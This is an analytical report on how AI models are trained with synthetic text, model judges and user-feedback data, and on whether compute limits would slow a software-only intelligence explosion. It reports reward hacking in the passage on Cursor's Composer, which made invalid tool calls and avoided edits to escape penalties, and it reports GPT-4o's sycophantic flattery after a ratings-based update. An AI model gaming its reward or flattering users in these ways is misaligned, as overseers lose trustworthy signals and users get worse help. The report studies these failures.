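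### A judge inside pre-training

Rewriting and front-loading change the text but keep the usual objective of predicting the next token. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, by Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta (2026), describes a method that changes the objective too. In this method, called self-improving pretraining, a finished model acts as a judge while the new one trains.

The training program cuts each document into pieces of 128 tokens. For each piece, it collects the original human text, up to 16 attempts the student writes from the preceding text, and in some cases a rewrite by the finished model. The judge scores these candidates, and training makes the student more likely to produce the best one and less likely to produce the worst. Early on, the student's attempts are poor, so the human text or the rewrite usually wins. The student's attempts win more often as it improves.

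The student was a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The judge was either GPT-OSS-120B, which is about 86 times larger, or an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that the team had trained for judging. In the main experiments, the team continued training an existing checkpoint. Training for factuality raised the student's average on five factual tests from 42.3 to 57.6, a relative gain of 36.2%. Training for safety raised its safety average from 76.9 to 91.1, a relative gain of 18.5%.

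Both percentages compare the student with its starting checkpoint. A student that continued ordinary pre-training on the same source of text is a fairer baseline, and it scored 44.0 on factuality and 75.5 on safety. The gains over that baseline are still 31% and 21%.

A more serious problem is that GPT-OSS-120B also marked most of the tests. A student trained to score well with this judge could do so without becoming much more accurate. Some tests needed no judge, and the smaller gains on those are better evidence of real improvement than the headline figures. The student trained for factuality improved from 22.4 to 27.7 and from 35.9 to 42.5 on the two multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Its average on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning rose from 47.6 to 50.5.

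The team also trained the same model from scratch and found that rewriting was enough to make the student safer, but that writing well required practice with feedback from the judge. Ordinary pre-training gave a safety score of 85.2. Training on rewritten text alone raised it to 96.7 but hardly changed the quality of the student's writing. When the judge also chose between rewrites and the student's own attempts, safety rose only slightly further, to 97.5, while the student's win rate against the original Llama model rose from 1.3% to 32.4%.

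Tan and colleagues argue that the student was not just copying a bigger model, since it did better on safety and quality than an untuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters. But the safety judge was a post-trained version of that model, trained further to judge safety. Outperforming the untuned model therefore doesn't rule out that the student absorbed what the judge learned from this additional training.

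Tan and colleagues also tried a related method in mid-training, using GPT-OSS-120B to insert "thoughts" into ordinary text wherever the author had skipped a step of reasoning. They trained a student model on the expanded text and then used RL to reward thoughts that helped it predict what came next. Finally, they gave it ordinary RL on mathematics problems. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) similarly prompts a model to simulate an expert's thinking at a marked point in a document.

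With Llama-3-8B, this raised the average on five reasoning tests to 38.4%, compared with 16.5% for a student mid-trained on plain text. The starting model got only 1.2% on GSM8K, which consists of school arithmetic problems, so some of this gain may have come from learning to answer in the expected format.

Qwen3-8B gained much less. The average of its five scores rose only from 59.0% to 59.5% with the extra mid-training. (The averages printed in the paper are much lower and don't match the individual scores.) Mid-training on plain text, or on thoughts without RL, made the model worse. Tan and colleagues chose Llama-3-8B for the main experiments because it had never been through mid-training, and they describe Qwen3-8B as the stronger base. The method may therefore do almost nothing for a model that has already had plenty of reasoning practice, even though it more than doubled the score of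 one that had little.

### Weighting the tokens that matter

During mid-training, *ReMiT* gives more weight to tokens that an RL-tuned model of the same size predicts better than the student does. Both models process the same documents, so the method needs no larger model or new text. It is based on the observation that RL changes a model's predictions mostly at a few tokens, such as "Therefore" and "So", that introduce the next step in an argument.

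For each token, let *g* be the logarithm of the RL-tuned model's probability for the actual token divided by the student's, minus the average of that quantity over the passage. The token's weight in training is

*w* = 2 / (1 + e^(−*g*)), kept between 0.8 and 1.2

A token with an average gap has a weight of 1, as in ordinary training. The weight reaches its maximum when the ratio of the two probabilities is 1.5 times what is typical for the passage. The student still learns to predict what the human author wrote, and the RL-tuned model only affects how much each token counts.

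The researchers tried this on three open base models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, mid-training each on 50 billion tokens. Compared with ordinary mid-training on the same data, the average score over ten tests was 5.2 points higher for OLMo-1B and 1.8 points higher for each of the other two.

They then put the OLMo models through the same post-training. The lead was 2.6 points after supervised fine-tuning, 1.4 after training on preferences between answers, and 3.4 after RL. For Youtu-LLM-2B, the lead was 2.5 points after fine-tuning and 2.7 after preference training. The gains lasted through post-training, and Youtu's grew slightly.

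The lead shifted to different tests during post-training. About half of OLMo's early advantage was on GSM8K and a test of following instructions. After RL, the ReMiT model was a point behind on GSM8K and less than a point ahead on instructions, because post-training had taught the ordinary model the same things. About 70% of the remaining lead came from two coding tests and stricter versions of those coding tests. Feedback into mid-training had partly taught the model earlier what post-training would have taught it anyway, and the lasting benefit was narrower than it appears from the averages.

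ReMiT also did better in the long run than knowledge distillation, which trains the student to match all of the teacher's probabilities, not just to focus where the teacher does well. A distilled OLMo model was 2.2 points ahead of the ReMiT one after mid-training but 1.9 points behind it after RL. The researchers think it had copied the teacher so closely that it had less room to adapt. A developer that judges a new dataset by the base model alone could therefore choose one that leads to a worse final product.

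### Model collapse

In 2024, many people expected loops of this kind to break down. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models deteriorate when each generation trains on text generated by the previous one, an effect they called model collapse. Rare material disappears from the output first, and the output becomes narrower and then meaningless.

A small statistical example shows the mechanism. Someone fits a bell curve to 100 measurements by the standard method, draws 100 new measurements from the curve, and repeats the process with the new measurements. The fitted curve is on average slightly too narrow, so each round loses about 1% of the variance. These small losses accumulate because nothing restores the lost variance, and after 100 rounds about 63% of the original variance is gone.

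Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues later analysed a simple linear model in which each generation learns from the last. If new synthetic data replaces all earlier data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If it is added to the original data and all earlier synthetic data, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times that of the first generation. The second case is closer to what developers do, since they don't discard human text between models.

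Tan and colleagues also produced a collapse while testing variants of their method. When the student trained on a single one of its own continuations at each step, with no judge, it came to write meaningless strings of words and symbols. It won 2% of quality comparisons but scored 99.5 for safety, higher than any other variant. When a judge chose among 16 continuations, the student won 71% of comparisons, even with the human continuation left out. However, the training rule also differed, so the judge may not explain all of the improvement, and each example still began with human text.

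Current recipes have both protections. They keep a large amount of human writing, and much of their synthetic text is rewritten from human documents. K2-Horizon's developers even added trillions of unchecked synthetic tokens without ruining the model. This is good evidence that one round of synthetic data is safe, but weaker evidence that ten rounds would be, because each teacher would itself have learned largely from synthetic text. An error shared by every generation would also pass through any filter those generations built.

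### Whether the gains compound

A software-only explosion needs more than a single improvement from each of these methods. Suppose the first round of a loop adds 5 points to a model's score and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The total gain will never exceed 10 points, however many rounds there are. For larger gains to continue, each round has to give the next generation of models something new to learn.

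The table lists each helper model and the model it taught in the main experiments. Gains are in percentage points over the closest comparison without the helper, and the tests differ between rows. A dash means that the main results do not include that figure.

| Experiment | Student | Helper | Gain before post-training | Gain after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akter and colleagues | 8B, from scratch | Text from Qwen3 and DeepSeek | 11.4 | 18.7 |
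| Tan and colleagues, factuality | Llama 2, 1.4B | GPT-OSS-120B | 13.6 | – |
| Tan and colleagues, thoughts | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-120B | 23.9 | 21.9 |
| Tan and colleagues, thoughts | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.5 | – |
| *ReMiT* | OLMo-1B | RL-tuned model of the same size | 5.2 | 3.4 |

The students with the largest gains all had much stronger helpers. These results show that a small model can catch up cheaply, which matters to a company that is behind. They provide little evidence about whether the best model in the world can produce a better one.

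Nemotron 3 Ultra is a possible counterexample, because it has 550 billion parameters and the Qwen3 models that wrote many of its questions have only 30 billion and 235 billion. But NVIDIA measured the benefit of the factual and legal collections on a 30-billion-parameter model, so the published gains aren't evidence that a weaker teacher helped a stronger student.

*ReMiT* comes closest to a real loop, since its helper is the kind of model a developer already has after finishing the previous version. It is also the only one of these experiments with a second round. The researchers used the RL model that came from ReMiT mid-training to guide another mid-training run, and the result was better than the first. That is encouraging, but two rounds on a 1-billion-parameter model are not enough to tell whether the gains were shrinking. A helper that had completed only 10% of its RL training still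 produced a gain, but a smaller one. The loop therefore only passes on skills that RL discovered, and each round depends on RL having added something since the last.

A frontier developer can create stronger teachers by specialising copies of its own model. NVIDIA trained more than ten copies of Nemotron 3 Ultra, each for a particular field, and then taught one model to match all of them. Microsoft also used specialised copies as teachers for MAI-Thinking-1. Both companies did this in post-training, but such specialists could also write or grade text for the next pre-training run. A model can also produce better training examples than its usual answers by making many attempts at each one and keeping those that pass a check.

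Judging may not always need a bigger model either. Tan and colleagues also taught the 1.4-billion-parameter student to assess its own writing. When it picked the safest of eight attempts, 98.2% of its choices were safe, compared with 99.4% when GPT-OSS-120B picked. However, a stronger model had taught it to judge. For mathematics, the team could reward correct verdicts using a program that checks answers, which gives the loop information that doesn't depend on any teacher.

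Compounding therefore looks most plausible in mathematics and code, where programs can check the work. In other domains, the experiments mostly show skill transferring from one model to another.

### The cost of making the data

Most of these experiments report the gain per token of training text, but on a fixed stock of chips the relevant measure is the gain per unit of compute. By a common rule of thumb, training on a token takes about six operations for each parameter the model uses, and generating one takes about two. Nemotron 3 Ultra uses 55 billion parameters per token, and the larger Qwen3 model that generated some of its training data uses 22 billion, so generating a token takes about 13% as much compute as training on it. For the smaller Qwen3 model, which uses 3 billion, the figure is about 2%.

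The true figures would be higher, since the writing model must also process its source text and the developer discards some of its output. Even so, for a large student model, rewriting and question-writing take little compute compared with the training run. A company can also reuse the text for several models.

With 16 attempts for each 128-token piece and a comparison of every pair, self-improving pretraining requires the judge to make 120 comparisons before the student learns from that piece once. Quality kept rising with the number of attempts, but the team stopped at 16 because of the compute required. Comparing every attempt with a single reference used less compute but gave worse results. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method is slower, but argue that it may be worthwhile once developers run out of new text, when more compute for ordinary pre-training would bring little improvement.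 That argument is reasonable for a company with growing hardware, but less convincing for one in a software-only explosion, which would have to take the chips from its experiments.

*ReMiT* does account for the compute its helper uses during mid-training. Running the helper on every document cuts training speed by 43%, but the model trained this way reaches the ordinary model's final score in less than a third of the GPU hours. The calculation leaves out the RL that produced the helper, which is fair if the developer would have done that RL anyway.

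### How often the loop can turn

Chan and colleagues mention three-month training runs. At that length, a company that trained its models one after another would complete at most four a year, or three if it needed another month each time to post-train the model and prepare new data.

By Cunningham and colleagues' simple measure, algorithmic efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. To match that rate, each generation would have to improve efficiency by about 26% if there were four generations a year, or about 36% if there were three. Accelerating progress would require larger improvements per generation or shorter runs.

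A company can avoid the wait by repeating only the post-training. At the K2 Team's pace of 13.3 days a round, it could do 27 rounds in a year on one base model. But if Akter and colleagues are right that a weak base limits what post-training can add, the rounds will eventually add less, and the company will need a new base model to continue.

A company could also update a base model by repeating only the end of pre-training. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra at a constant learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, for most of the run. It then lowered the rate over the last 5 trillion tokens, a quarter of the run, while switching to better data. A company that saved its model just before this phase could repeat it with improved data, which would take about three weeks if the whole run took three months. The repeat could not change the network's design or anything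 learned in the first three quarters, but it would bring much of the newest data into the base model.

Researchers can also test their ideas before a model is finished. A test of 100 billion tokens, like those NVIDIA used for its new questions, is half a per cent of a 20-trillion-token run. Even at full model size, it would take about half a day on the same chips. Each generation could therefore include hundreds of improvements to the data, and a few large steps a year might add up to fast progress. But short tests can mislead, as K2-Horizon's small runs might have.

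The length of a run is also partly a choice. If better data and algorithms made training twice as efficient, a company could match its last model in six weeks instead of three months. It would then repeat the feedback loop twice as often, but each new model would be no more capable than the one before. To get a more capable model from the same chips, it would have to train for longer than six weeks.

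## What deployment data has added so far

Users know things that a model writing training text for its successor doesn't know and can't work out, such as what they meant by a request and whether the answer worked. Several companies now collect this information and train on it, and one can release a new version of its model every five hours. But nearly all the published systems only tune an existing model. The closest known case of such data helping to create a new model is Grok 4.5, and its developers have not published a measurement of what the data contributed.

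### From a conversation to a training example

A developer needs permission before training on users' data. Cursor may train on a user's code, prompts and editor actions if the user has turned off Privacy Mode, according to the policy text in ConductAtlas' *Cursor Data Use & Privacy Overview*. GitHub began training on some users' sessions with its coding assistant, Copilot, by default in April 2026. Dora (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Data Training Policy in 2026*, describes finding the setting already switched on. OpenAI and Anthropic also leave the choice to users' settings. An opt-out default gives the developer data from everyone who never checks their settings.

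Shopify, which provides software for online shops, has described the later steps in unusual detail. Its agent answers merchants' questions, such as which products are almost out of stock, by writing a database query, running it and explaining the result. A merchant may never say whether the answer was right, so Shopify needs another way to check it.

It starts with a scoring guide that covers completeness, execution, response quality and safety. Two product experts independently score 25 randomly chosen conversations, and Shopify measures their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

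κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two experts who agree on 80% of conversations, when chance alone would give 60%, have a kappa of 0.5. If kappa is only about 0.2, Shopify treats the guide as ambiguous and rewrites it. It then tunes a model to apply the guide, aiming for a judge that agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with each other. Shopify checks whether the judge would have picked the winners of past A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of a product. Shopify also deliberately makes one behaviour worse to see whether the judge's score for that behaviour falls.

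The judge searches anonymised conversations for failures. The system uses several frontier models to diagnose each failure, merges their comments into a single instruction, and replays the conversation with that instruction inserted before the merchant's message. New attempts that pass become training examples, and human annotators correct those that fail. Every day, Shopify fine-tunes a smaller model on all the examples collected so far and then applies RL, with the judge's score as the reward.

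Shopify says the smaller model now outperforms the frontier model the company started with, but it publishes no quality scores. It estimates that serving this traffic with a frontier model could cost $27 million a year, compared with about $1 million for its own model. A smaller model is cheaper to run whatever its training data, so the merchants' data helped only by making the small model good enough. Frontier models also diagnosed the failures, so part of what the small model learned came from them. Shopify's loop repeats only post-training and produces no new base model.

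### What accepted and rejected work can teach

Cursor gets a clearer signal from Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key, so each decision becomes a label without a separate request for feedback. The model handles over 400 million requests a day.

Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance that the programmer will accept, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

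0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so the model learns to stay silent when its chance of being right is lower. The training method needs reactions to the current version of the model, because that version might not make the choices users reacted to in an older one. Cursor therefore releases each update to users and collects fresh data, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

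The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted almost the same number of suggestions as before. The model improved the product by interrupting users less often, but the figures don't show that it became much better at writing code.

The labels also contain errors. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's system that counts a suggestion as rejected unless the programmer's next action is to press Tab within 10 seconds. It therefore labels a good suggestion as rejected if the programmer spends 11 seconds checking it.

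Cursor trains Composer, its model for longer coding tasks, on how users respond after the model changes the code. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours that collects billions of tokens from user sessions, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it for regressions. They argue that a simulation can reproduce a programmer's computer fairly well but not the programmer, so training on real sessions removes a source of error.

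In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of its edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't say how many five-hour cycles this took. The gains are small, but even small gains are valuable to a company that can repeat them often.

Composer also learned ways to earn reward without helping. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

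Both of Cursor's loops adjusted models that were already in use. Neither post reports that the lessons reached a later pre-training run.

A measured outcome would be harder to game than a keystroke. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests agents that are told after each task only whether the final state of a database was correct. It compares this feedback to a customer confirming that a problem is solved, or a reviewer signing off on the work. The agents store what they learn in an external memory, and their parameters stay fixed. The feedback is always right in the experiment, but a real customer may close a support request because she has given up.

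Outcomes also arrive late. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks and get feedback from users only every few hours. They think this feedback will be more informative, because the user will be judging finished work.

### Learning from ordinary conversation

Most chatbot users don't rate the answers they get, but their next message often shows what was wrong with the last answer. Several research groups have tried to learn from these follow-up messages using WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. People got free access in exchange for sharing their logs.

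Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the fact that a model can often correct itself once it has read a complaint. Their method goes back to the original answer and compares two probabilities for each token:

advantage = log [ *P*(token, given the conversation and the user's next message) / *P*(token, given the conversation alone) ]

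In the paper's example, a user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet. The model outputs "yes" followed by an explanation, and the user complains. The model assigns the extra words a lower probability when the complaint is in its context than when it isn't, so their advantage is negative and training makes them less likely. If the user's next message changes the subject instead, the probabilities with and without that message are nearly equal, and training barely changes the model.

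Researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations from a subset of WildChat that another group had selected because it contained feedback. The model's score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares answers, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval, which tests instruction following. With 14,000 randomly chosen conversations, the gains shrank to 1.4 and 0.6 points, and the model did slightly worse on hard mathematics and coding questions. The selected subset contains only about 3% of WildChat.

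How the developer uses the conversations matters even more than which ones it uses. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, the new method raised the AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 46.1, while ordinary fine-tuning on the logged answers from the same subset lowered it to 18.9. Many of those answers came from older models such as GPT-3.5, and users expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that fine-tuning therefore taught the model to imitate answers that were often worse than its own.

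The method can pick up personal preferences quickly. Qwen3-4B learned to give the short, casual answers that a simulated user liked, and after 50 exchanges a judge preferred its answers to the original model's more than 85% of the time. This is a modest version of the continual learning that Patel wants, since it changes the model's parameters and not just its instructions. But the user was another model, and the skills needed for a job are much harder to learn than a conversational style.

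Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, are less optimistic. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers to WildChat requests, then trained smaller models on those answers. In one version, GPT-4o-mini also saw the user's complaint about the original answer. The table gives the scores of one of these smaller models, Vicuna-7B, on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 short questions, and WildBench has longer, more complex requests from real users.

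| Training examples | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Random requests, with new answers | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| Requests that had led to complaints, with new answers | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| The same requests, with answers that took the complaint into account | 6.86 | 23.4 |

The complaints helped on short questions and hurt on long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the complaints taught the student to guess at unstated wishes, which is unhelpful when a request is already clear. On WildBench, random requests worked best. The users contributed realistic tasks, but their reactions added nothing, and most of the improvement presumably came from GPT-4o-mini.

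User feedback was hard to detect. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to find it in complete conversations, the model missed nearly two-thirds of it, and about four in ten of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. Praise was rare and sometimes misleading, because some users praised a model to encourage it to do something harmful. A developer that rewarded every praised answer would sometimes train its model to break the developer's safety rules.

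Better filtering may solve part of this problem. Peng, Qi and colleagues (*WildReward*, 2026) extracted 186,000 pieces of feedback from WildChat and used them to train a model to score answers. It matched or beat scoring models trained on conventional human comparisons, and it improved as the number of different users grew. Peng and colleagues then used it to improve other models in post-training. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also reports gains from user conversations, and predicts further major gains if a deployed model keeps learning from its own users. Its experiment used a fixed dataset, so that prediction remains untested. None of these groups pre-trained a new model on what they had extracted.

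### When ratings made a model worse

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to a combination of post-training changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changes involving memory and fresher data.

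Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. An honest answer scores 8 on the main reward and 5 with users, while a flattering one scores 7 and 9. If user ratings make up 10% of the total reward, the honest answer wins by 7.7 to 7.2. If they make up 30%, the flattering answer wins by 7.6 to 7.1. Above a weight of 20%, training reinforces flattery, even though the same ratings may be useful for most other answers.

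OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. Three days after completing the release, OpenAI began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of rating that the new reward used. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users expose a model's tricks because they are trying to get things done. That is plausible for code, which often fails visibly, but many people enjoy flattery and rate it highly. OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

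OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the ratings, so the ratings probably contributed but are not proven to be the sole cause. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks including thumbs-up data at all is risky, but OpenAI says the signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

The company could at least return to an earlier version within a day. A developer that had put badly chosen feedback into a new model's pre-training could go back to its old model just as quickly, but removing the feedback's effect from the new model might take months of retraining.

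### Grok 4.5

Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026 after training it jointly with Cursor. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, covering existing software and developers' work with coding agents. This is far more data than post-training on ratings normally uses, and about as much as some complete pre-training runs used a few years ago.

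Cursor doesn't name the training stage. In a post reproduced by Backlist, Musk wrote that SpaceXAI had added a lot of Cursor data to a Grok model called V9-Medium in "supplementary training". When he posted this, fine-tuning was under way and RL had not begun. If V9-Medium became Grok 4.5, usage records were added to the model before post-training, probably in what other developers call mid-training.

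Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports SpaceXAI's claim that Grok 4.5 outperforms Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on several important benchmarks, though not competitors' largest and latest models. These results can't be credited to the Cursor data, because the developers also trained the model on scientific problems and research papers, and used agents to build difficult RL environments. They also haven't published results for a comparison model trained without the Cursor data.

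An earlier snapshot of Cursor's own code was mistakenly included in the training data. This gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on Cursor's in-house benchmark, so Cursor left that result out of its announcement. Other companies could easily make the same mistake, because when they train on enormous numbers of real projects, it is hard to be sure that none contains the answers to their tests.

### Why volume is a poor guide

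A popular chatbot can produce trillions of tokens quickly. If it has 1.2 billion weekly users and each exchanges 5,000 tokens a week with it, that comes to 6 trillion tokens a week, or about 312 trillion a year. If users write a tenth of these, they contribute about 31 trillion tokens a year, slightly more than the 30 trillion that Microsoft used to pre-train MAI-Thinking-1.

Much less than that is likely to be useful. If half of the users allow training, about 16 trillion tokens remain. If 3% of those come from conversations with clear feedback, the share that the WildChat filter kept, that leaves about 0.5 trillion tokens, equal to 3% of K2-Horizon's pre-training data. The other conversations could still supply realistic requests, as in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, but the developer would need a good source of answers.

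Many of the requests would also be nearly the same. A developer learns very little from the ten-millionth request to make an email more polite. A question that only one user has ever asked may be valuable, but rare questions are often the easiest to trace to a person. The details a company has to remove to protect someone's privacy, such as an unusual medical history or the terms of a contract, may be what made the example worth learning from.

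The model generates the other nine-tenths of the tokens. Training on all of them would mostly teach the next model to imitate the current one, including its mistakes. The fall in Qwen3-4B's score shows how harmful that can be when the logged answers are worse than the student's own.

A user's reaction can fix this only if it contains enough information, and most contain little. Accepting or rejecting a suggestion conveys at most one bit, so even if each of Tab's 400 million daily requests led to such a choice, users would supply at most 50 megabytes of judgement a day. These judgements can still be useful because they concern the model's own decisions in real situations, but they amount to very little data compared with the text around them.

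Chat logs also usually end before the outcome is known. When someone asks for help with a salary negotiation, the developer has a record of the advice but not of the resulting salary. This seriously limits how well chat records can supply the practice Reed thinks models need. Coding tools have an advantage because the program that makes a suggestion can later check whether the code is still there.

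### Competition for coding records

AI companies have shown strong interest in these records. *Feeding the machine*, a late-2025 feature in The Verge, estimated that AI developers spent over $10 billion on training data that year, based on rough figures from investors and industry insiders. Cursor had pointed out that its users produce the kind of data developers were buying, and OpenAI and xAI were reportedly interested in it.

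SpaceX, which now owns xAI, later exercised an option to buy the whole company for $60 billion, according to Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5*. The price isn't a measure of the data's value, because SpaceX was also getting a popular product, its revenue and its staff. The purchase also doesn't show that the data has already improved a model.

Owning the tool does give a company access that a model supplier lacks. Cursor's agreements forbid outside model companies from storing its users' data or training on it, according to the policy text that ConductAtlas tracks. If a programmer turns off Privacy Mode and uses an OpenAI model through Cursor, only Cursor, not OpenAI, is allowed to learn from the session.

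In August 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, and proposed a shutoff date of 12 November. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI says it made the decision because it isn't confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, which it says xAI has broken before. The statement doesn't mention the value of users' data, but the decision also limits what Cursor can learn. OpenAI said it would not provide future models before the shutoff, so Cursor would get no records of programmers working with those models, while OpenAI could keep collecting its own through Codex.

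## Whether software progress continues when compute is fixed

Training on users' records takes chips, like every other way of improving a model. If a company's stock of chips stopped growing, it could not enlarge its final training runs, and it could run more experiments only by making them smaller. Automated researchers would then find better methods more slowly, and those methods would help less, because some of the most important ones work well only at large scale.

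### What companies' spending shows about experiments

The shortage version of the synergy argument depends on σ, which measures how easily research labour can replace compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from the choices of four AI companies. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024, with 27 observations that each describe one company in one year.

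Their method relies on prices. If chips get cheaper relative to wages, a company that wants its research done at the lowest cost will use more chips per employee, and the size of the shift shows how well chips replace people. With *K* for research compute, *H* for staff, *w* for the wage and *p* for the price of compute, the equation is

ln(*K*/*H*) = σ × ln(*w*/*p*) + constant

The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ, is 2.58, which means that when wages doubled relative to the price of compute, companies used about six times as much compute per employee. At a value this far above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, so enough automated researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

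Whitfill and Wu then consider that experiments may have to grow with the models they are meant to improve. If the largest training run takes 100 times as much compute as before, an experiment at a tenth of its size also takes 100 times as much. They therefore divide a company's research compute by its training compute to get the number of near-frontier experiments it can run. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

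| Sample or method | σ if experiments keep a fixed size | σ if experiments grow with frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute priced differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, so labour and compute are complements even in the first version. In their model, a value below 1 caps research output, so an explosion requires *a*, the direct effect of existing efficiency on further improvement, to be above 1, which they find fairly implausible.

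The same spending supports different conclusions in the two versions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the price per operation falls tenfold while the largest training run grows 100-fold, so that a near-frontier experiment costs ten times as much. Over the same years, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. In the version that counts operations, they bought far more compute as it became cheaper, so it must be a good substitute for labour. In the version that counts near-frontier experiments, they spent more on experiments even though each one had become more expensive, presumably because they couldn't do without them.

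The data can't show which interpretation is right, because prices, wages and the size of training runs all followed steady trends. The measurements are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data, even though the second version is supposed to measure its effect. Josh You estimates that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs that year. The wrong ratio would not matter if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

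Whitfill and Wu see a reason to favour each version. The first uses better data. But if it were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the result, yet doing so reversed it. They plan randomised trials to get a better answer.

### How much small experiments can tell

A company could get around the compute shortage if small experiments reliably predicted full-scale results. If runs with a thousandth of the compute were good enough, it could do a thousand times as many. However, a fixed advantage of this kind would raise the pace of research only once. For the pace to keep rising, automated researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting from small runs.

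More efficient training doesn't help by itself in this version of the model. It increases the effective compute used for each experiment and for the company's largest AI model by the same factor, so the experiments remain just as small in comparison.

Some evidence suggests that small training runs can reveal even very large advances. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older network design that reads text one token at a time. The models had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight chips. Even at this size, the transformer's lead clearly grew with compute. Someone who knew what to look for could therefore have found one of the field's most important advances with very little compute.

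But they knew what to look for because others had spent years learning how to train transformers. A new method is usually badly tuned at first and has to compete with an old one that people have refined for years. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other ideas look bad at small scale but good at large scale. Reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2, and researchers who tested it there might have given up on it. The forecast ranking of K2-Horizon's data mixtures changed with model size, which suggests that even routine choices can go wrong.

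Small experiments are therefore probably good enough for refining familiar methods, but much less reliable for finding new ones whose benefits appear later. How much this matters depends on which kind of advance has produced most of the progress.

### Advances that need scale

A scale-dependent advance is a software improvement whose benefit appears or grows only when models are trained with more compute. Gundlach and colleagues measure the benefit as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. A method that halves the compute needed at every scale has a constant gain of 2. The transformer's gain over the LSTM was about 6 in training runs of 10^15 operations, and it grew as runs used more compute.

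They fitted a curve to each design:

error above the minimum = *k* × *C*^(−α)

Here *C* is training compute and *k* is a constant. The exponent α is 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's error falls faster as compute grows. To match the error of a transformer trained with compute *C*, the LSTM needs more compute by a factor proportional to *C* raised to the power 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39. Every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies this factor by about 2.4, even if nobody improves the transformer.

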